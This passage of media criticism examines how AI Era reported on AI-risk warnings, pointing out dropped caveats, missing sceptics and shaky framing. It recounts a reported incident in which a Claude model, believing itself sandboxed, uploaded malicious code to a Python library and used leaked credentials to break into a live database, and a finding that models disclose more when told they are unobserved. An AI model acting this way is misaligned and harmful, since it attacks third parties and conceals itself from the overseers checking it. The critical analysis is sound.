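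AI Era left out a caveat from Hubinger. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about AI that might soon improve itself. TMTPost kept this caveat in a two-paragraph news item. AI Era had far more space, but the caveat would have fit awkwardly with the rest of its article, which is mostly about what existing models had just done.

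That part draws on an Anthropic report of 9 September about four security incidents. Staff had told Claude, the company's AI model, that it was in a sealed simulation, but had accidentally left it connected to the internet. One version, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious code to a public library of Python software. Fifteen security vendors installed it, and the model used one vendor's leaked credentials to enter a live database. AI Era explains the configuration mistake and describes the steps in order, so a patient reader can follow them. But it leaves out Hubinger's caveat, which makes the break-ins look like the basis for his 10%, although he was thinking of systems that do not exist yet.

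This part of the article also resembles the warning Bengio published a day later. AI Era reports that when researchers told the model the conversation was private, it was more likely to admit that it might cause real harm. This suggests that a model may hide its judgement from the people checking it, but does not show that training taught it to. AI Era raises the possibility of concealment, but only after comparing the model to a killer absorbed in a game who smells real blood. It later asks whether a superintelligence told to solve global warming might decide to eliminate humanity.

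### Arguments, sceptics and missing voices

AI Era translated Coxon's statement at length, including his explanation of why people build something they fear. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not really absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. The article also includes his demand for an agreement among American laboratories to limit their speed, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. It thus gave readers both his reasoning and his proposed remedy, unlike AI Era's three-sentence post on Hinton two months later.

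The framing of Coxon's posts is less reliable. AI Era describes his tone as despairing, yet in its own translation he is optimistic about the potential for coordination. It calls him a core researcher at Anthropic, but Zimubang reports that he was at OpenAI until July, so he had been in his new job for about two months at most. A summary at the top of the Wallstreetcn copy refers to a 10,000-character denunciation, but Coxon wrote seven posts, which come to fewer than 1,000 characters in AI Era's translation. Wallstreetcn's editors, rather than AI Era, may have written that summary.

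The article mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bengio, so it doesn't help readers tell their positions apart. It introduces "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and lists figures for Hinton and for Roon, an OpenAI researcher. Such figures don't show whether a person wants safety tests or a worldwide shutdown. AI Era also says, without giving a source, that most researchers used to put the chance below 1%.

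AI Era's article also leaves out LeCun and every other sceptic. It quotes Coxon insisting that the warning is no marketing stunt and the commentator Nathan Calvin saying that it is not hype for Anthropic's stock market flotation, but it quotes nobody who makes that accusation. Axios did report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them. Ng and LeCun argued essentially the same in 2023. Dong's report for Wallstreetcn also included Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, who blamed the summer's break-ins on weak security around the models and not on any inner drive towards autonomy.

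AI Era's article quotes no Chinese researcher, company or official. The omission is odd in a Chinese report on a global race, especially because Coxon was proposing a deal among American laboratories. A reader in Beijing might reasonably ask what Chinese laboratories would do in the meantime.

AI Era ends the article in its own words, writing that in the next ten years people will either tame AI or possibly be destroyed by it. Just before that, it complains that few people dare to call for a slowdown. But the same article quotes Altman on the urgency of slowing down, and three days earlier AI Era ran a headline in which OpenAI's chief scientist said that all humanity must hit the brakes.
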